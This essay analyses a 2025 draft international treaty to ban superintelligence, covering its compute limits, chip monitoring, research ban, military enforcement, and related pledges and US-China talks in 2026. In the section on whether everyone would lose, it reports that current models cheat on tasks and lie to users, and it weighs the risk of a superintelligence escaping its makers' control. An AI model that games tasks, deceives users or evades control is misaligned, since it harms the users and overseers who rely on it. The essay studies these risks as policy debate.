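In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation, published a more detailed proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute's leaders believe that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist.

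Scher and colleagues' main limit applies to training, in which developers run data through an AI model and adjust its internal numbers until it performs well. The amount of arithmetic this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), is a rough guide to how capable the model will be. They would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict these before training.

| Training run | Rule |
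|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No restriction |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only approved methods |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, apart from authorised exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Prohibited |

Training DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of the time, took about three times the computing that the upper limit allows. Companies could keep running models they had already trained, however large.

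The treaty would also cover AI chips, using Nvidia's H100 as the standard unit of computing power. Within 120 days, each member would have to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into facilities that inspectors could visit. The owners could keep the chips and use them for permitted work. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach the lower training threshold and two years to reach the upper one, so small unmonitored groups would be of little use to a violator.

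Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not safely test for that ability, so the proposed treaty would presume that anyone who exceeded its limits without permission was trying to build a superintelligence.

### Article VIII and the ban on research

Limits on computing would not stay effective for long by themselves, because researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train AI. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and 16 chips could produce it in a week. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years' worth of computing on its own.

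Article VIII of the draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop;
- ways of spreading training across many sites, or of evading the limits;
- better methods for manufacturing AI chips;
- faster or more efficient chip designs.

A technical body would sort this work into "controlled" research, which governments would monitor, and "prohibited" research, which they would have to stop. Members could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, could continue if it did not advance general abilities.

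That boundary would be at least as hard to draw as the one in the American policy on gain-of-function research. A better way to train a model that designs drugs might also be a better way to train a general-purpose model. The rule could also face a constitutional challenge in the United States. Scher and colleagues cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this violates freedom of speech. In 1979 the government sued a magazine that planned to describe the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case.

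### Who would enforce it

Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States halted development, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, developers elsewhere might catch up within a couple of years. A ban on superintelligence is therefore a weakest-link problem, and the treaty has to cover every state that could build it.

The United States and China would form the Executive Council, which could later admit other states. States that stayed out could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them, and might face sanctions. They could still rent computing time in monitored data centres, unless members stopped that too. Like the trade measures in the Montreal Protocol, the embargo would be a credible threat because members would want it for its own sake.

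Any member could ask for an inspection of a suspicious site, and if the Executive Council agreed unanimously, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. The United States and China could therefore each veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote to stop it. Scher and colleagues instead rely heavily on American and Chinese intelligence agencies to watch each other.

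Article XII is the most contentious part. It would let a member with credible evidence that somebody was building superintelligence sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres if sanctions and diplomacy had failed or there was no time for them. The member would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and why, avoid harming civilians where practical, and stop once the threat was gone. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The Executive Council would review each attack afterwards, though its unanimity rule would probably let the United States and China each block a finding against itself.

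A state outside the treaty would have made no such promise. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the cyberattack that destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and the air strikes on Iran in 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, but China and the United States, the two countries best able to build superintelligence in secret, do. An air strike on either could start the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent.

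Scher and colleagues reply that states already use force against weapons programmes they fear, so it is safer to write down when they may do so. Clear rules could deter a violator and restrain an attacker looking for an excuse. But the legal basis they propose, the self-defence clause of the United Nations Charter, is weak. The clause refers to a state that has suffered an armed attack, and lawyers have long disagreed about how far it permits striking first.

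### How visible is AI development?

Inspectors of AI would have an advantage over inspectors of biological laboratories, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips that very few companies can make. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC produces about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones. A single Dutch firm, ASML, makes a machine essential for producing them. Intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100 chips, partly from its electricity use, although groups of fewer than 100 chips might be very hard to find.

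Making and using chips on this scale is a large, slow and rare undertaking, like producing fissile material for a bomb. Nuclear inspectors already use more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals, so monitoring a few thousand data centres seems possible, although the nuclear comparison is only partly accurate.

| | Nuclear weapons | Dangerous pathogens | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
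| Scarce ingredient | Plutonium or enriched uranium | Often none | Probably thousands of advanced chips |
| Civilian uses of the technology | Power stations and a few others | Medicine and biotechnology | Much of the economy |
| How the requirement changes | Hardly at all | Falls as methods improve | Falls by about two-thirds a year |
| Work that is hardest to detect | Assembling the bomb | The experiment itself | Research on algorithms |

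The first difficulty is civilian use. By the standards of Vaynman and Volpe, AI as a whole falls into the "dead zone", because its military and civilian uses look alike and it is spreading through every industry. The draft treaty tries to avoid this by controlling large training runs and leaving most uses of AI alone. Inspectors might be able to distinguish training a model from running one, since training requires chips to exchange far more data. Connecting the chips with slow cables would prevent training but still allow them to run models. Chips that could securely report their own use may need another two to five years of development. Until then, inspectors would have to stay on site or make sure the chips were switched off.

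This division between training and use is already weakening. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that running existing models would do little to help anyone build superintelligence. AI companies now use their models for much of their programming and research, so this assumption is no longer reliable. Inspectors would also have to check what the models were working on, which could expose the secrets of companies and their customers. The draft treaty would allow inspectors less access to sensitive military sites, where a government would be most likely to hide a forbidden project.

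Research on algorithms is closer to the biological case, because it leaves little physical evidence. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Member states would offer asylum to whistleblowers. Monitoring is more practical because relatively few people are involved. Leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, and perhaps a few hundred people are essential to the most advanced work. However, a small team pursuing a different approach to AI might need only ordinary computers, and its rivals might never notice.

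Even perfect monitoring would not stop a government from openly leaving the treaty. That government would still have its chips and could quickly begin a forbidden training run. If members destroyed their chips and chip factories, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the benefits of the AI they already had. Scher and colleagues chose to let members keep their chips, so their treaty depends on other states being willing to act fast.

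### Would everyone really lose?

The argument that this race is lose-lose rests on the risk that developers could lose control of the AI they build. Training an AI system produces billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from them what the system will try to do. Scher and colleagues note that current models sometimes cheat on tasks and lie to users, despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. If a far more capable system had aims that nobody intended, its makers might be unable to stop it. The system would then threaten the state that won the race as much as the states that lost. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable, and note that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against much smaller risks.

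An opponent of the ban can answer that the 10 per cent comes from opinion surveys, not measurement. Engineers have made many technologies safer by building them and studying how they fail. They might learn to control stronger AI in the same way, perhaps with AI doing much of the research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be unable to solve the problem or may be untrustworthy, and that nobody might survive to correct a mistake with a superintelligence. Their treaty would let researchers keep studying existing models but not stronger ones, so a halt could last for decades without producing the scientific consensus needed to end it.

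The possible benefits of superintelligence are also very large. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose superintelligence would halve that number by curing diseases, but building it now carries a 10 per cent risk of killing all 8.2 billion people alive. The expected death toll would be 820 million. Each year of delay would mean 30 million deaths that superintelligence could have prevented, so a halt that removed the whole risk would save lives on balance only if it lasted less than about 27 years. With a 1 per cent risk, the limit would be just under three years. This calculation leaves out future generations, whose interests could justify a much longer wait, and it counts the death of a 90-year-old as equal to that of a child. Still, it shows why people who take extinction seriously can disagree about a long ban.

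Supporters of the ban can argue that the world could still have most of these cures, because the treaty permits AI for drug discovery and medicine. No one knows whether specialised systems could achieve as much as a superintelligence. The further they fall short, the larger the benefit b in the worked example, and the weaker the claim that every state would be better off abstaining.

Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would give up the American lead in AI, but the United States could keep using its existing models and chips and would lose only the chance to extend its lead. China might have the stronger objection, because the treaty would stop research on better chips and let the United States veto any sale of chip-making equipment to China. A Chinese official might reasonably see this as a permanent version of the American export controls that Beijing already opposes. To accept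 the treaty, China would have to believe that superintelligence was more dangerous than remaining behind.

Some critics fear the enforcers of a ban more than the technology, because a government that can track researchers, censor their publications and inspect every large computer could easily abuse those powers. Scher and colleagues answer that the race is more likely to end in tyranny, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of the world's most powerful technology. This answer assumes that the winner can control the superintelligence, whereas the argument that it could cause extinction assumes that the winner cannot. Either could happen, but a high probability of one limits the probability of the other. The ban is worth having only if it removes more risk than it adds through war and repression, and nobody has a good estimate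 of either.

### Companies that would slow down if others did

The blogger thezvi reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that, in a Future of Life Institute poll of American adults, 64 per cent agreed with the position in the institute's statement and 5 per cent supported the status quo. The 64 per cent combined people who wanted superhuman AI delayed until it was proven safe and controllable with people who never wanted it built. The institute also campaigns for the ban, so an independent poll would be better evidence. Support for waiting until AI is safe also does not show that the same people would accept a halt while China continued.

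Companies have been more open about their conditions for pausing. Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it withdrew that promise and said it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that AI companies admit outside evaluators and then coordinate the pace of their work, and that governments eventually cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that "Dario is right", but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of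 military SI*, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned two months later that people might lose control of a superintelligence and urged researchers to leave the "default path".

These are mostly statements of conditional restraint, and they fit a stag hunt. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would make the same statements, because it too would benefit if its rivals slowed down and it gives up nothing by making them. The promise to admit evaluators is better evidence, since outsiders could embarrass the company or reveal its secrets. It also helps with the main problem in a stag hunt by letting rivals check what a company is doing. But it does not oblige any company to slow down, and a company can withdraw it, as Anthropic did with its earlier promise.

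On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on superintelligence at the White House. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It has no legal force, and a company could probably keep every promise in it while building a superintelligence.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

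President Trump has repeatedly refused to restrict AI. At a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November 2026, he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" and called the technology "almost completely good", according to VOA. He also said that "we have to watch it". A government that holds this view does not think it is in a lose-lose race. In the worked example, it would put b above 2, so it would see even a perfectly verifiable ban as a loss.

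Still, in September his administration and China set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The American announcement called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese one called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI of every kind, and the dialogue is not a negotiation about whether to build the systems that the October 2025 statement would prohibit.

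Both announcements promised another exchange no later than November. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and President Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called on both countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to the state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

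Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. China promised greater cooperation on AI in its account of the talks, but neither side announced a major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). Three days before the meeting, the United States had restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, over Chinese objections. That rule was the only binding measure among these events, and it was meant to slow China rather than restrain both countries.

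Sharing test methods could bring the two governments' estimates of the danger closer together, which better inspection could not do. A channel for reporting incidents is useful after an accident, but neither government could use it to find out whether the other had a secret project.

Talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person's decision, show how slowly binding rules can come even when most states want them. More than 120 countries met in Geneva in November 2026, and nearly 100 wanted binding rules quickly, but the United States, Israel and Russia objected. Because the talks require everyone's consent, the countries gave themselves two more years to develop proposals, which may turn out to be optional, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). Armies already use weapons with some of these abilities,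 so the objectors would be giving up a known advantage. A ban on superintelligence would cover something no army yet has, and it could begin with two states instead of 120, though one of those two currently rejects the idea.

Some politicians want to act sooner. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called in November for a ban on superintelligence that "can't wait until 2027". Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, argues against waiting for another warning. If training methods keep improving at the rate Scher and colleagues assume, then by the end of Trump's term in January 2029, a training run at their upper limit will produce a model that would take about nine times as much computing to train today. To get the same protection, the next president would need a much stricter limit and inspectors who could find much smaller groups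 of chips.
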